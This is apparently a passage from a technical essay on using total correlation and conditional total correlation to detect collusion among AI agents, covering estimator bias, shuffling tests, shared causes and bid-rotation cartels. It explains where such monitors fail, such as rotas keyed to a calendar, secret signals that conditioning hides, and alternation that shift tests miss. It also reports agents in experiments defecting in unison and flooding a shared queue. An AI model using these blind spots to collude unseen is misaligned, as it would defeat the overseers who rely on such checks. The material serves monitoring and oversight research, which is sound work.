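The estimate is zero only if the frequency of every combination exactly equals the product of the separate frequencies. Since total correlation can't be negative, a deviation in any direction raises the estimate, and errors from different logs don't cancel out. *A Tutorial for Information Theory in Neuroscience* explains the bias in the same way. *Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities* (2015) illustrates it with 5,000 simulations of a system whose true mutual information was zero. The average estimate was positive.

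### The size of the bias

The bias comes from the entropies. Chance makes the observed frequencies more uneven than the true probabilities, so the plug-in entropy is too low on average. *Data efficiency, dimensionality reduction, and the generalized symmetric information bottleneck* (2023) derives by how much. After N independent rounds, the frequency of a choice with probability p(x) has an average squared error of p(x)(1 − p(x))/N. To second order, each squared error lowers the entropy by itself divided by 2p(x). Adding this up over K possible choices gives

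Σ (1 − p(x)) / (2N) = (K − 1) / (2N) nats.

The formula for total correlation subtracts the joint entropy, so an underestimate of the joint entropy pushes the total up, while underestimates of the separate entropies push it down. The joint table has far more cells than the separate ones, so the upward push normally wins. If M is the number of joint cells and agent i has Kᵢ options, the net effect is

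bias ≈ [M − 1 − Σ(Kᵢ − 1)] / (2N ln 2) bits.

For four agents with two options each, the numerator is 16 − 1 − 4 = 11, so 200 rounds give a bias of 0.04 bits. For ten such agents it is 1,024 − 1 − 10 = 1,013, and even 5,000 rounds leave a bias of 0.15 bits. (It is no coincidence that ten agents also have 1,013 subgroups of two or more. With two options each, every subgroup adds one way in which the joint distribution can depart from independence.)

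The next table compares the formula with the actual average of the plug-in estimate for independent agents that toss fair coins.

| Agents | Rounds | Rounds per joint cell | Bias by the formula | Actual average | Highest possible total correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 200 | 12.5 | 0.04 bits | 0.04 bits | 3 bits |
| 10 | 5,000 | 4.9 | 0.15 bits | 0.15 bits | 9 bits |
| 10 | 200 | 0.2 | 3.7 bits | 2.5 bits | 9 bits |
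| 20 | 5,000 | 0.005 | 151 bits | 7.7 bits | 19 bits |

The formula fails in the last two rows because its derivation assumes that each frequency is close to its probability, and none is when most joint cells are empty. A log of N rounds contains at most N different combinations, so the measured joint entropy can't exceed log₂ N, which is 12.3 bits for 5,000 rounds. Twenty fair coins have a true joint entropy of 20 bits, and the missing 7.7 bits show up as dependence in the plug-in estimate.

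George Miller devised the first correction for this bias, according to *To BEE or not to BEE* (2025), which compares entropy estimators. The usual version, called Miller–Madow, adds (m − 1)/(2N) nats to each entropy, where m is the number of cells that occur in the log. It is least effective when the bias is largest. In 200 rounds, ten independent agents use only about 182 of their 1,024 cells, and the correction lowers the average estimate from 2.5 bits to 1.9, though the true value is zero. *Bias in O-Information Estimation* reports a similar problem for O-information, which measures whether redundancy or synergy prevails. Three independent variables looked strongly synergistic when there were fewer samples than joint outcomes. A Miller–Madow correction removed only part of the error, and the estimates still had to be compared with simulations of independent systems.

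Subtracting the bias calculated for independent agents isn't right either, because dependence changes the bias. Four agents that always make the same choice use only two of their sixteen cells, so the numerator is 2 − 1 − 4 = −3. After 200 rounds, their plug-in estimate is about 0.01 bits too low on average, and subtracting 0.04 bits would increase the error.

### The same number as a classical test

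Statisticians have long used the G-test to check tables of counts for independence. Its statistic is

G = 2 Σ O ln(O/E),

where O is the observed count in a joint cell and E is the count expected from independent agents with the same individual frequencies. Dividing G by 2N gives exactly the plug-in total correlation in nats. An overseer who has computed one has therefore computed the other.

If the agents are independent and the cells are well filled, G approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with M − 1 − Σ(Kᵢ − 1) degrees of freedom, the numerator of the bias formula. The mean of a chi-squared distribution equals its degrees of freedom, so the test implies the same average estimate for independent agents as the bias formula, and it also gives the spread around that average. For four binary agents there are 11 degrees of freedom, and G exceeds 19.7 in 5% of logs from independent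 agents. With 200 rounds, a G of 19.7 corresponds to 0.071 bits. A measured value of 0.06 bits is therefore unremarkable, but 0.10 bits would be hard to attribute to chance.

The approximation becomes inaccurate sooner than the bias formula does. For ten binary agents and 5,000 rounds, the 5% threshold is 0.157 bits. The actual average estimate for independent agents is 0.153 bits, rather than the 0.146 that the formula gives. That error is small relative to the average, but the estimates cluster so closely around their average that about 30% of logs from independent agents exceed the threshold, instead of the intended 5%.

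Dependence can also be statistically significant but too weak to matter. With 100,000 rounds, for example, four binary agents with a total correlation of only 0.001 bits would almost certainly fail the test of independence.

### Estimators for prices, timings and hidden states

Counting works only for behaviour with a few distinct values. Prices, response times and hidden states vary on a fine scale, and sorting them into bins discards detail. Several estimators avoid binning, but each makes its own assumptions.

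The simplest assumes that the agents' numbers have a joint normal distribution. Total correlation then depends only on the table R of ordinary correlation coefficients between the agents:

TC = −½ log₂ det R,

where det is the determinant. Renganathan and Bachman (2026), in *Learning What to Evaluate*, use this formula in engineering design to decide when running some of several expensive simulations can stand in for running them all. For three agents whose correlations are all 0.5, the determinant is also 0.5, so the total correlation is 0.5 bits.

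The formula needs much less data than counting because it estimates one number per pair of agents instead of one per joint cell. Ten agents have 45 pairs, so 45 replaces 1,013 in the numerator of the bias, and 200 rounds give a bias of only 0.16 bits. *Gaussian Partial Information Decomposition* (2023) reports that biases remain large at moderate sample sizes even for normal data, but it can correct for them because the bias of a normal entropy is known. The bigger risk is that the data are not normal. Agents that follow the "differ" rule from the first section have zero correlation in every pair, so the formula gives 0 bits instead of 1. With hidden states, the recorded numbers can outnumber the samples, which makes the determinant zero and the estimate infinite.

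Nearest-neighbour estimators don't assume any particular shape for the distribution. In the best-known one, published by Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger in 2004, the overseer treats each round as a point with one coordinate per agent and measures the distance to, for example, its third-nearest neighbour. The overseer then counts how many rounds lie within that distance on each agent's coordinate alone. Rounds that are close on one coordinate tend to be close on all of them if the agents are dependent, but many are not if the agents are independent. The method assumes that the density of points is roughly constant within each small neighbourhood, so it suits a few agents with moderate dependence. With many agents, even the nearest neighbours are far away, and when agents match almost exactly, the points lie along a line much thinner than the neighbourhoods. Repeated values, such as prices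 rounded to the dollar, also cause problems because they make many distances exactly zero.

Neural networks can handle longer lists of numbers. Bai, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Total Correlation with Mutual Information Estimators*, split total correlation into mutual informations and estimate each with a network. One way to split it is the chain from the first section, which adds one agent at a time. The other divides the agents into two halves, A and B, and uses

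TC(all) = TC(A) + TC(B) + I(A; B),

then divides each half again until only single agents remain. Most of the networks learn to tell real pairs of records from pairs matched at random. The better they succeed, the higher the estimate.

Bai and colleagues proved that if every mutual information estimate is a lower bound, their sum is a lower bound on total correlation, and the same holds for upper bounds. In principle, one of each would bracket the true value. They tested this on four normally distributed variables, each a list of 20 numbers, with true total correlations from 2 to 10. Three lower-bound methods stayed below the true value. The upper-bound method also started below it and rose above it only as training progressed, so a poorly trained "upper bound" can be too low. At each level of total correlation, they trained on 256,000 samples (4,000 batches of 64), far more than most logs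 of AI agents would supply. They knew of no unbiased estimator in this family.

Adding up estimates also adds up their errors, and *Understanding the limitation of Total Correlation Estimation Based on Mutual Information Bounds* (2023) traces biases in the total to this kind of decomposition. The individual terms can also be unreliable. Song and Ermon (2020), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, showed that under some conditions the variance of MINE, a popular neural network estimator, can grow exponentially with the true mutual information. An estimator that works well on normally distributed data may not work well on other data, so Czyż (2023), in *Beyond Normal*, built test distributions with long tails and sparse links whose true mutual information is known.

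Another approach is to train a network to predict behaviour. You et al. obtained their lower bound for a single robot by training models to predict its next state and action from its history, and comparing the predictions with the robot's own choice probabilities. An overseer could adapt this by predicting each agent's behaviour from that of the agents earlier in the chain, though You et al. did not try it.

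*Amortized Vine Copulas for High-Dimensional Density and Information Estimation* (Safaai, 2026) presents one of the newest estimators, which again works with pairs of variables. It replaces each variable with its ranks, which leaves total correlation unchanged, and writes the joint density as a product of two-variable pieces. Some pieces describe two variables directly, and others describe two variables given the values of certain other variables. The mutual informations from all the pieces add up to the total correlation. A single network, trained beforehand on simulated pairs, estimates every piece.

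The method is fast, but it still needs long logs. In a test on non-normal data, its error in mutual information was 2.8% with 30,000 samples and 104.5% with 1,000. For total correlation among 50 variables linked in a chain, its average error was 0.187 nats, against 0.201 for the nearest-neighbour method. That difference could easily be chance, and both methods started from the correct assumption that only neighbours in the chain were linked. Safaai also checked whether processing one variable raised the estimated mutual information, which the data processing inequality forbids. The estimate rose in 10 of 160 datasets with the new method and in 25 with the nearest-neighbour method.

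Safaai's method assumes that the link between two variables keeps the same form whatever the values of the others, which can fail for groups of agents. Under a "differ" rule for prices, the first two sellers are on opposite sides of their average price when the third is above its own, and on the same side when it is below. Pooling the two cases cancels the link, so the method would give a total correlation of zero when the true value is 1 bit. It also uses a grid of 64 by 64 cells, which limits each piece to about 6 bits, too little for nearly identical hidden states.

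Sometimes the overseer only wants to know whether there is any dependence. *Coverage correlation* (2025) presents a test of whether several variables are mutually independent. The test gets its significance levels from a central limit theorem instead of from shuffling the data. Its coefficient is not total correlation and cannot be interpreted in bits.

### How much dependence a log can certify

An overseer might want a guarantee instead of an estimate, such as "with 99% confidence, these agents share at least 50 bits". McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that no method can give large guarantees of this kind without assumptions about the data. Take any procedure that computes a lower bound from N samples and is right at least 99% of the time whatever the true distribution. With 50 or more samples from any distribution, the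 bound is at most

2 ln N + 5 nats

with a probability of at least 96%. In bits this is 2 log₂ N + 7.2, or 22.5 bits for 200 samples and 31.8 bits for 5,000. Certifying 100 bits would take more than 90 trillion samples.

The proof is a version of the birthday problem. Suppose two agents' behavior is so varied that no combination of their actions occurs twice in the log. A much simpler pair could also have produced a log without repeats, because N draws from somewhat more than N² equally likely outcomes usually contain none. The simpler pair has an entropy of only about 2 ln N nats, and mutual information can't exceed entropy. A procedure that is valid for every distribution has to allow for the simpler pair, so it can't certify more than about 2 ln N nats of mutual information.

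With two agents, total correlation is mutual information, so the limit applies to it. With n agents, an overseer who certifies each of the n − 1 terms in the chain faces the limit on every term, and the certified total still grows only with the logarithm of N. The limit matters for free text and hidden states, where the true value may be hundreds of bits, but hardly matters for a few agents with two options each, whose total correlation is at most a few bits. McAllester and Stratos also found an error in an earlier proof that MINE needs only a modest number of samples.

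An overseer can still detect dependence, since showing that a value is above zero takes far less data than certifying that it is large. Good estimates without guarantees may also be possible. McAllester and Stratos propose using a model's predictions to estimate two entropies and taking the difference, but the result is neither a lower nor an upper bound.

### Shuffled data

Shuffling shows what value the same log would give by chance. It needs no formula for the bias and works with any estimator:

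1. Compute total correlation from the real table, with one column per agent and one row per round.
2. Put each agent's column in a new random order, separately from the others. Every agent keeps exactly its own frequencies, but the rows now combine choices from unrelated rounds.
3. Recompute total correlation with the same coding and the same estimator.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 1,000.
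5. Compare the real value with the shuffled ones. The p-value is (1 + the number of shuffled values at least as high as the real one) / (1 + the number of shuffles).

Adding 1 in the last step counts the real table as one of the possible arrangements, so the p-value can't be zero. The easiest mistake is to shuffle whole rows instead of separate columns. That keeps each row's choices together, so every shuffled table has the same total correlation as the real one.

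Shuffling solves the G-test's problem with ten agents and 5,000 rounds, because the shuffled tables have the same poorly filled cells as the real one. But it can't make up for having too few rounds. Suppose two of ten agents copy each other and the rest are independent, which adds 1 bit of true total correlation. With 200 rounds, the plug-in estimate averages 2.5 bits for shuffled data and about 2.7 bits for the real agents, an excess of 0.17 bits, or a sixth of the true value. The same 200 rounds would be plenty for the copying pair alone, since the estimate for two binary agents has a bias of only 0.004 bits. Testing all 45 pairs would find the copying agents, but it would also give 45 chances of a false alarm and would miss any group that follows the "differ" rule.

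### When each column should not be shuffled freely

Free shuffling assumes that the order of the rounds doesn't matter. Suppose two independent agents each repeat their last choice 95% of the time. Their records consist of long runs, and two long runs can easily overlap by chance. Shuffling breaks up the runs, so the shuffled values are too low. With 200 rounds, a test at the 5% level would find dependence between these agents about half the time.

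The overseer can avoid this problem by shifting the records instead of shuffling them. The overseer moves each agent's record forward by a different random number of rounds and puts the part that runs off the end back at the beginning. This keeps each agent's runs and habits but breaks the alignment between agents. With two agents and 15 rounds, however, only 14 shifts are possible, so the p-value can't fall below 1/15, or 6.7%. The test also misses agreements that look like habits. If two sellers have agreed to alternate at the low price, every shifted record still alternates, so the total correlation is as high in the shifted records as in the real ones.

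Shifting doesn't help when behaviour drifts, because it pairs the early part of one record with the late part of another. The overseer can instead shuffle within blocks of time, as Papadopoulos and Psannis did for agents that explored less as they learned. The blocks must be short enough that behaviour is stable within each, but long enough to contain enough observations to shuffle.

A third case is a shared context, such as the same question or the same state of the market. The overseer should then shuffle each agent's choices only among rounds with the same context. The two agents from the previous section that always gave the obvious answer had a total correlation of 2.32 bits across many questions. Shuffling across all rounds would give a baseline near zero and make the agents look coordinated. Shuffling only among rounds with the same question leaves 2.32 bits in every shuffled table,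 so the shared questions account for all of the correlation. This method works only if contexts recur, because a question that appears once has no other rounds to shuffle with.

### Estimation choices in a study of language-model agents

The time-delayed measures in Riedl's number-guessing experiment have the same upward bias as total correlation. Riedl used two bins and small subsets of agents, but even then the tables take many observations to fill. The table for a pair covers both agents' current states and their joint next state, which makes 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 cells. The same table for all ten agents would have over a million.

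Riedl also added half a count to every cell before computing frequencies. These pseudo-counts, known as Jeffreys' prior, prevent zeros and reduce spurious dependence, but in a short log they make up a large share of the data. Half a count in each of 16 cells adds 8 imaginary observations, while one of his checks used only the first 10 rounds of each game, which contain 9 real steps from one round to the next. For a total correlation of ten binary agents, which has 1,024 cells, the pseudo-counts would add 512 imaginary rounds, more than twice the real data in a log of 200. As a further check, he used the Miller–Madow correction.

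He compared the results with two kinds of shuffled data. The first swaps guesses among the agents within each round, which keeps the group's sum but destroys any lasting roles, such as one agent always guessing high. According to his appendix, the second cuts the game into blocks of two rounds and reorders the blocks for all agents together, which disrupts how one round leads to the next. He used 200 shuffles for the main results and subtracted the median shuffled value from the real one.

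An overseer shouldn't copy either method for total correlation. Reordering blocks for all agents together moves whole rows, so it doesn't change same-moment total correlation. Exchanging guesses within a round tests whether it matters which agent made which guess, not whether the agents are independent. If all ten agents always make the same guess as one another, the exchange changes nothing.

Riedl's results, which support some coordination beyond chance, depend partly on estimation choices. The share of groups with significant synergy in pairs was about 32% in the main analysis, but 20% with three bins and also 20% with the Miller–Madow correction and a different definition of redundancy. In another test, only about 3.5% of groups had a p-value below 0.05, less than the 5% expected by chance, yet the combined p-value across all groups was below 10⁻¹⁶. Either many groups narrowly missed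 significance, or a few p-values of exactly zero dominated the combination. Adding 1 to both counts, as in step 5 above, would rule out the second explanation.

### What to report

A total correlation in bits means little without the number of agents and rounds, how their behaviour was coded, the estimator, the shuffled baseline and an uncertainty interval. The overseer should also state the shuffling method, because a free shuffle, a shift and a shuffle within contexts test for different kinds of dependence.

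A common way to get an interval is the bootstrap. It draws rounds from the log at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original log, then recomputes the total correlation, and repeats this many times. If neighbouring rounds depend on each other, it should draw whole blocks or runs instead. Resampling adds sampling noise a second time, which roughly doubles the bias. For four independent binary agents and 200 rounds, the plug-in estimate averages 0.04 bits and the bootstrap values centre on about 0.08. An interval taken directly from these values would often exclude the true value of zero, so the overseer has to correct for the bias and use the shuffled data to test whether there is any dependence.

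Suppose four agents choose between two options for 200 rounds, and two of them match 80% of the time. The true total correlation is 0.28 bits. A typical report would read: "Four agents each chose between two options in 200 independent rounds. The plug-in estimate of total correlation was 0.32 bits, out of a possible 3. In 1,000 free shuffles, the median was 0.04 bits and the 95th percentile was 0.07, giving p = 0.001 for the estimate. The estimate exceeded the median by 0.28 bits (95% interval 0.17 to 0.39)."

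## Telling collusion from shared causes and ordinary teamwork

Four agents trade in the same market and never interact. In each round they all see the same signal, which is equally likely to point up or down. Each agent follows it 90% of the time, buying on "up" and selling on "down", and makes its mistakes independently of the others. All four agents make the same choice in 66% of rounds, compared with 12.5% if their choices were independent, and their total correlation is about 1.20 bits.

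The dependence disappears when the overseer looks at the "up" rounds alone. In those rounds, each agent buys with 90% probability whatever the others do, so the total correlation is 0. It is also 0 within the "down" rounds.

### Conditional total correlation

Conditional total correlation replaces every entropy in the definition of total correlation with the entropy that remains once a variable Z, such as the signal, is known:

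TC(X₁, …, Xₙ | Z) = H(X₁ | Z) + … + H(Xₙ | Z) − H(X₁, …, Xₙ | Z).

To compute it, the overseer sorts the rows of the table by context, meaning the value of Z, and works out the ordinary total correlation within each context. The conditional total correlation is the average of these values, weighted by how often each context occurs:

TC(X₁, …, Xₙ | Z) = Σ p(z) TC(X₁, …, Xₙ | Z = z).

The next table does this for the four traders and for a second group, in which agent 2 secretly copies agent 1.

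| Group and rounds | Sum of separate entropies | Joint entropy | Total correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contact, all rounds | 4 bits | 2.80 bits | 1.20 bits |
| No contact, "up" rounds | 1.88 bits | 1.88 bits | 0 bits |
| No contact, "down" rounds | 1.88 bits | 1.88 bits | 0 bits |
| One copier, all rounds | 4 bits | 2.27 bits | 1.73 bits |
| One copier, "up" rounds | 1.88 bits | 1.41 bits | 0.47 bits |
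| One copier, "down" rounds | 1.88 bits | 1.41 bits | 0.47 bits |

The conditional total correlation is 0 for the first group and 0.47 bits for the second, because the copier repeats agent 1's mistakes as well as its correct choices. Ordinary total correlation would not have revealed the copier, since four traders who had no contact but followed the signal 95% of the time would score 1.87 bits, more than the group with the copier.

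The drop from 1.20 bits to 0 follows from an identity:

TC(X₁, …, Xₙ) − TC(X₁, …, Xₙ | Z) = I(X₁; Z) + … + I(Xₙ; Z) − I(X₁, …, Xₙ; Z).

Each of the four traders' choices carries 0.53 bits about the signal, for a sum of 2.12 bits. Together the choices reveal only 0.92 bits, since the signal contains only 1 bit. The difference of 1.20 bits is repeated information. In other cases this difference can be negative, and conditioning on the signal then raises the total correlation.

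Conditional total correlation is an average over contexts, so it can hide strong dependence in a rare context. Suppose four agents act independently except during a market crisis, when one private coin toss decides for all of them. The total correlation is 3 bits in a crisis, but if crises make up 5% of rounds, the conditional total correlation is only 0.15 bits. The overseer should therefore look at the value for each context as well as the average.

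Conditioning also requires more data, because each context needs enough rounds of its own. For four independent binary agents, spreading 200 rounds evenly over ten contexts raises the average plug-in estimate from 0.04 bits to about 0.5. The overseer should therefore compare the result with the same estimate on data shuffled within contexts.

In a large test of language models, a shared input, the question, accounted for almost all of the correlation between errors. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open-weight models to questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. The agents were grouped in teams but answered before any communication. Fortuna and Bertalanič measured ordinary correlations between errors, not total correlation. Across questions, the errors of two answers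 from the same model had a correlation of 0.906. Within a question and a run, teammates' errors were practically uncorrelated, with values from −0.010 to +0.032 depending on the model.

The run mattered because some runs used a different version of the prompt. When Fortuna and Bertalanič controlled for the question but not the run, the correlation between teammates rose as high as 0.65 for one model. An overseer who had recorded the questions but not the prompt version would have had good reason to suspect those agents of collusion, even though they were not colluding.

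### Agents built on the same model

Instances of one language model tend to make the same choices, and different models do so more than one might expect. Most of the evidence concerns wrong answers, since two accurate models will agree on the right ones anyway. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. When two models both missed a question, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard, compared with 33% for random picking, and 42% of the time on the other, compared with 13%. Agreement was higher for models from the same company or with the same architecture, and for more accurate models even after allowing for those similarities. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed, though Kim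 and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

Random picking is an easy baseline to exceed, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and would attract unrelated models, or people, too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, and attributes this partly to tempting wrong options. A comparison with people is more informative. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. But the human figures come from other research, and presumably from other questions.

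Mixing model families removes only some of the shared error. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had pairs of models judge the same claims and used simple classifiers to read each model's verdicts from its hidden states. The correlation between errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families. The share of false claims that both models accepted barely changed, at 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them with one type of classifier, and 8.4% and 8.9% with another. The paper also cites Kohli (2026), who found that a panel of nine frontier models acting as judges was worth only about two independent votes.

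Agents also make similar choices in open-ended work. Anthropic calls agents "low variance" in the August 2026 report that described the 18 identical branch names. When the company asked a group of agents to each build something impressive, over half chose either a ray tracer, which renders images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. In a writing workshop with no guidance on subject, several agents in several runs gave their first story the same title, "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, all the agents settled on one strategy and defected at the same time, which lowered their rewards. Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more, since they will have different histories and won't all be Claude.

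Such similarity can do damage without any collusion. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents shared a job queue with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. Many had the same idea of checking the queue about 30 times a second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests, and 117 got through.

Conditioning on the model leaves the total correlation unchanged if every agent in the log runs on the same model. Conditioning sorts the rows by model, and with only one model, all the rows fall in the same context. Suppose one model buys 90% of the time and another buys 10% of the time, and an overseer starts many runs, each with four agents on a single model picked at random. Across runs the total correlation is 1.20 bits, by the same arithmetic as for the market signal, but conditional on the model it is 0. An overseer who has only deployed the first model can't make this comparison.

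The total correlation in that overseer's log would already be 0, because each agent buys independently with a probability of 90%. A shared model that never changes makes the agents' choices match, but it correlates them only when they also share an input that varies. The model then determines how similarly they react to that input. This can mislead an overseer who records the input too coarsely. If two agents read the same contract and the log gives only its topic, both may misread the same clause, and their matching mistakes will look like a link between them. Conditioning on the exact text would remove the link, provided the same text recurs.

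Swapping the model behind some of the agents, while keeping their inputs unchanged, provides the variation missing from the log. If the dependence falls, the shared model was at least part of the cause. How far it might fall can be estimated from Fortuna and Bertalanič's figures. Across questions, the correlation between two answers was 0.906 when they came from the same model and 0.591 when they came from different models. If the errors were normally distributed, which is only a rough approximation here, the mutual information would fall from 1.24 bits to 0.31.

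Dependence that remains after swapping in different models does not prove collusion, because different models can behave alike. A drop in dependence does not rule out collusion either, because some schemes might work only when the participants reason alike, and the swap would break those too.

### Agents that divide the work

Suppose a team of four agents works through a queue of jobs. Exactly one agent takes each job, and all four are equally likely to take it. Each agent has an entropy of 0.81 bits because it takes a quarter of the jobs, and the four entropies add up to 3.25 bits. There are four equally likely outcomes, so the joint entropy is 2 bits and the total correlation is 1.25 bits. The team scores slightly higher than the four traders who followed the same signal.

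Without dependence, the team would do badly. If each of four agents independently took a job with probability 1/4, exactly one agent would take it 42% of the time. No agent would take it 32% of the time, and several agents would duplicate the work the remaining 26% of the time.

In *Action-Graph Policies*, Gupta, Hare and colleagues (2026) study tasks of this type, in which exactly K of N agents must act. They calculate that when two of five agents must act, agents acting independently succeed at most 34.6% of the time. This limit assumes that all five act with the same probability. If the same two agents always acted, the team would always succeed, and its total correlation would be 0 because no agent's behaviour would vary.

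Fixed roles don't help when the right pair keeps changing, as it did in an experiment by Gupta and colleagues. Each of six agents saw a private score, and the two with the highest scores had to act while the others held back. Gupta and colleagues put the highest possible success rate for independent agents at 32.9%. Existing training methods reached between 23% and 45%. Their method, which lets each agent consider the others' situations before it chooses, reached 95.7%. Perfect play in this game has a total correlation of 1.60 bits, which falls to zero after conditioning on the six scores, since the scores determine who should act.

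Some useful dependence remains even when the overseer knows everything about the situation. Vyaltsev, Andreychuk and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Master-Mind*, train agents to find paths without colliding. In their simplest case, two agents meet in a corridor wide enough for one. Either can go first while the other waits, but they collide if both go and are stuck if both wait. With three existing methods, the agents communicated but drew their final actions separately, and about half of the joint actions were valid. With the new method, they exchanged tentative choices over several rounds before committing, and 94.8% of the joint actions were valid after four rounds and 99.9% after twelve.

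If the two solutions are equally common, the actions have a total correlation of 1 bit. Conditioning on the whole layout leaves it at 1 bit, because the layout doesn't determine who goes first. Vyaltsev and colleagues prove a general version of this for agents that are meant to reproduce an expert's joint actions. If the agents draw their actions separately, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the expert's distribution and theirs is at least the expert's conditional total correlation, however well they have learned. Any relevant information that some agents lack makes the divergence larger. The theorem concerns reproducing an expert that varies between solutions, which isn't necessary for avoiding collisions. A fixed right of way would also prevent collisions in the corridor, and it would leave no dependence between the actions.

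### Rotation in a cartel

Firms that rig bids often take turns winning. One member of the cartel submits a serious bid, and the others stay out or bid too high to win. If four firms each win a quarter of the contracts in an irregular order, the table of who made the serious bid has the same four outcomes, with the same probabilities, as the team's table of who took each job. The total correlation is 1.25 bits in both cases. The pairwise sum and O-information are also the same, as is any other quantity computed from the joint distribution. To tell the team from the cartel, the overseer needs other information, such as the prices, the costs, or what the agents were permitted to arrange.

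Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI*, call this the boundary problem and list it as an open challenge. They also warn that penalizing all coordination would discourage legitimate cooperation between agents. An operator who penalized every rise in total correlation would also penalize a team that divides up its work to avoid duplication.

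Rotation can arise among honest competitors. A firm that has just won a contract has less free capacity, so its costs rise and it bids higher next time, which lets another firm win. In *Using Bid Rotation and Incumbency to Detect Collusion*, Kawai, Nakabayashi and colleagues (2021) distinguish this from collusion by looking only at auctions where the two best bids were almost equal. Under competition, which of the two firms wins is nearly random, so narrow winners and narrow losers should have the same average backlog of work. If a cartel gives the next contract to whoever has waited longest, narrow winners will have a smaller backlog on average. The same comparison, applied to incumbency, can detect a cartel that reserves each contract for the firm that held it before.

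Kawai and colleagues tried this on auctions for school milk in Ohio, where dairies had testified that they did not undercut each other's bids to existing customers. In auctions with only implicated dairies, narrow winners were significantly more likely to be incumbents than narrow losers were. Auctions with no implicated dairies showed no significant difference, although that sample was more than ten times as large. The method worked because it used bid sizes and each firm's history, and a record of who won would not have been enough.

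### Conditioning on the wrong variable

Conditional total correlation can suggest collusion where there is none, and it can hide collusion if the overseer conditions on whatever coordinates it. *Deciding Between Competition and Collusion* (Bajari and Ye, 2003) mentions "phases of the moon" rotation schemes, which cartels have used to allocate contracts. Suppose four sellers use the calendar in a similar way, so that seller 1 has the low price in rounds 1, 5 and 9, seller 2 in rounds 2, 6 and 10, and so on. Their total correlation over the whole log is 1.25 bits. An overseer who conditions on the position in the four-round cycle gets 0, because that position determines every price.

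Conditioning on the round number itself is worse. Each round number occurs only once in a single log, so every context has one row. The plug-in entropy of a single row is 0, so the estimated total correlation is 0 however the agents behave. If behaviour drifts, conditioning on blocks of a hundred rounds would be a reasonable compromise, because the rota repeats 25 times within each block and so still shows up in the estimate.

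A conditional total correlation of 0 shows that Z accounts for the dependence, but not whether Z is itself a means of collusion. If the "market signal" at the start of this section had been a secret instruction from a ringleader, all the numbers would have been the same.

The opposite error is to condition on a result of the agents' choices, which can create dependence between independent agents. Suppose two agents independently buy or sell with equal probability, and the price rises if both buy, falls if both sell, and stays the same otherwise. When the price hasn't moved, one agent must have bought and the other sold, so you can infer either choice from the other. This happens in half of the rounds, so the conditional total correlation given the price change is 0.5 bits, even though the ordinary total correlation is 0.

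Selecting which rows to keep can cause the same error. Suppose the four agents that each independently took a job with a probability of 1/4 have a log that keeps only the jobs exactly one agent took, because the rest failed. Each agent is equally likely to be the one that took a logged job, so the log has a total correlation of 1.25 bits and is indistinguishable from that of the well-organized team or the rotating cartel. Logs of completed tasks, closed deals or flagged incidents carry this risk.

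The usual safeguard is to condition only on variables fixed before the agents chose, such as the day's wholesale cost. This can still fail if agents tend to repeat their choices. Yesterday's price change resulted from yesterday's choices, so conditioning on it will create some dependence between today's choices as well as yesterday's.

### Bajari and Ye's test for rigged bids

Economists have a well-developed version of this approach for procurement auctions. In Bajari and Ye's model of honest competition, each firm knows its own cost but not its rivals' costs. All the firms can see some things that affect costs, such as how far each firm is from the site and how busy it is. Once the economist controls for this public information, honest bids should be independent, so their conditional total correlation should be 0. Cartel members often submit phony high bids to look like competitors, and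 if they prepare these bids together, some dependence will usually remain.

Bajari and Ye applied the test to contracts for sealing road surfaces in Minnesota and the Dakotas between 1994 and 1998. They divided each bid by an engineer's cost estimate and used a regression to predict this ratio from the firm's distance, workload and local experience, along with the distance of its nearest rival and the workload of its least busy rival. They then tested whether the residuals, the parts of the bids that the regression didn't explain, were correlated between any two firms. This checks only for linear dependence between pairs, so it is narrower than conditional total correlation and would miss a group that follows the "differ" rule.

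Of 23 pairs of firms with at least four contracts in common, 4 failed the test at the 5% level, when about one would fail by chance. Three of these pairs rarely bid against each other. The fourth, firms 2 and 4 in Bajari and Ye's numbering, both bid on 67 contracts, and their residuals had a correlation of −0.52. If the residuals were normally distributed, their total correlation would be 0.23 bits. Phony bidding could produce a negative correlation, since one firm bids high whenever the other is supposed to win.

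The regression itself may explain part of this figure. It gives each contract its own baseline, which forces the residuals for that contract to add up to zero. Three was the most common number of bidders in these auctions, and with three independent and equally variable bidders, this constraint alone would produce a correlation of −0.5 between any two. Recording prices as differences from their average has the same effect. The effect can't have been uniform, since firms 2 and 5 met on 76 contracts with a correlation of only −0.15. But zero is the wrong benchmark for these residuals, and running simulated independent bids through the same regression would give a better one.

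Bajari and Ye also tested whether a firm's bid depended on its rivals' costs alone, as it should under competition, or on who the rivals were. Firms 2 and 5 failed this test, and the owners of both had been punished for rigging bids in the 1980s. But Bajari and Ye also compared the profit margins that each explanation implied with what two industry veterans considered realistic. Collusion would have required far higher margins than the veterans thought realistic, so Bajari and Ye ultimately put the probability of competition close to 1.

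The main objection to the test is that a shared cost missing from the data looks just like collusion. Bajari and Ye give the example of two firms that always use the same subcontractor's quote while a third does not. When the quote is high, both firms bid high, so their residuals are correlated. Bajari and Ye's own first regressions showed many failures. When they described the pattern to contractors, the contractors said that experience with a state's regulations matters, and adding a variable for it removed many of the failures. Nobody could suggest a missing variable that would explain the result for firms 2 and 4.

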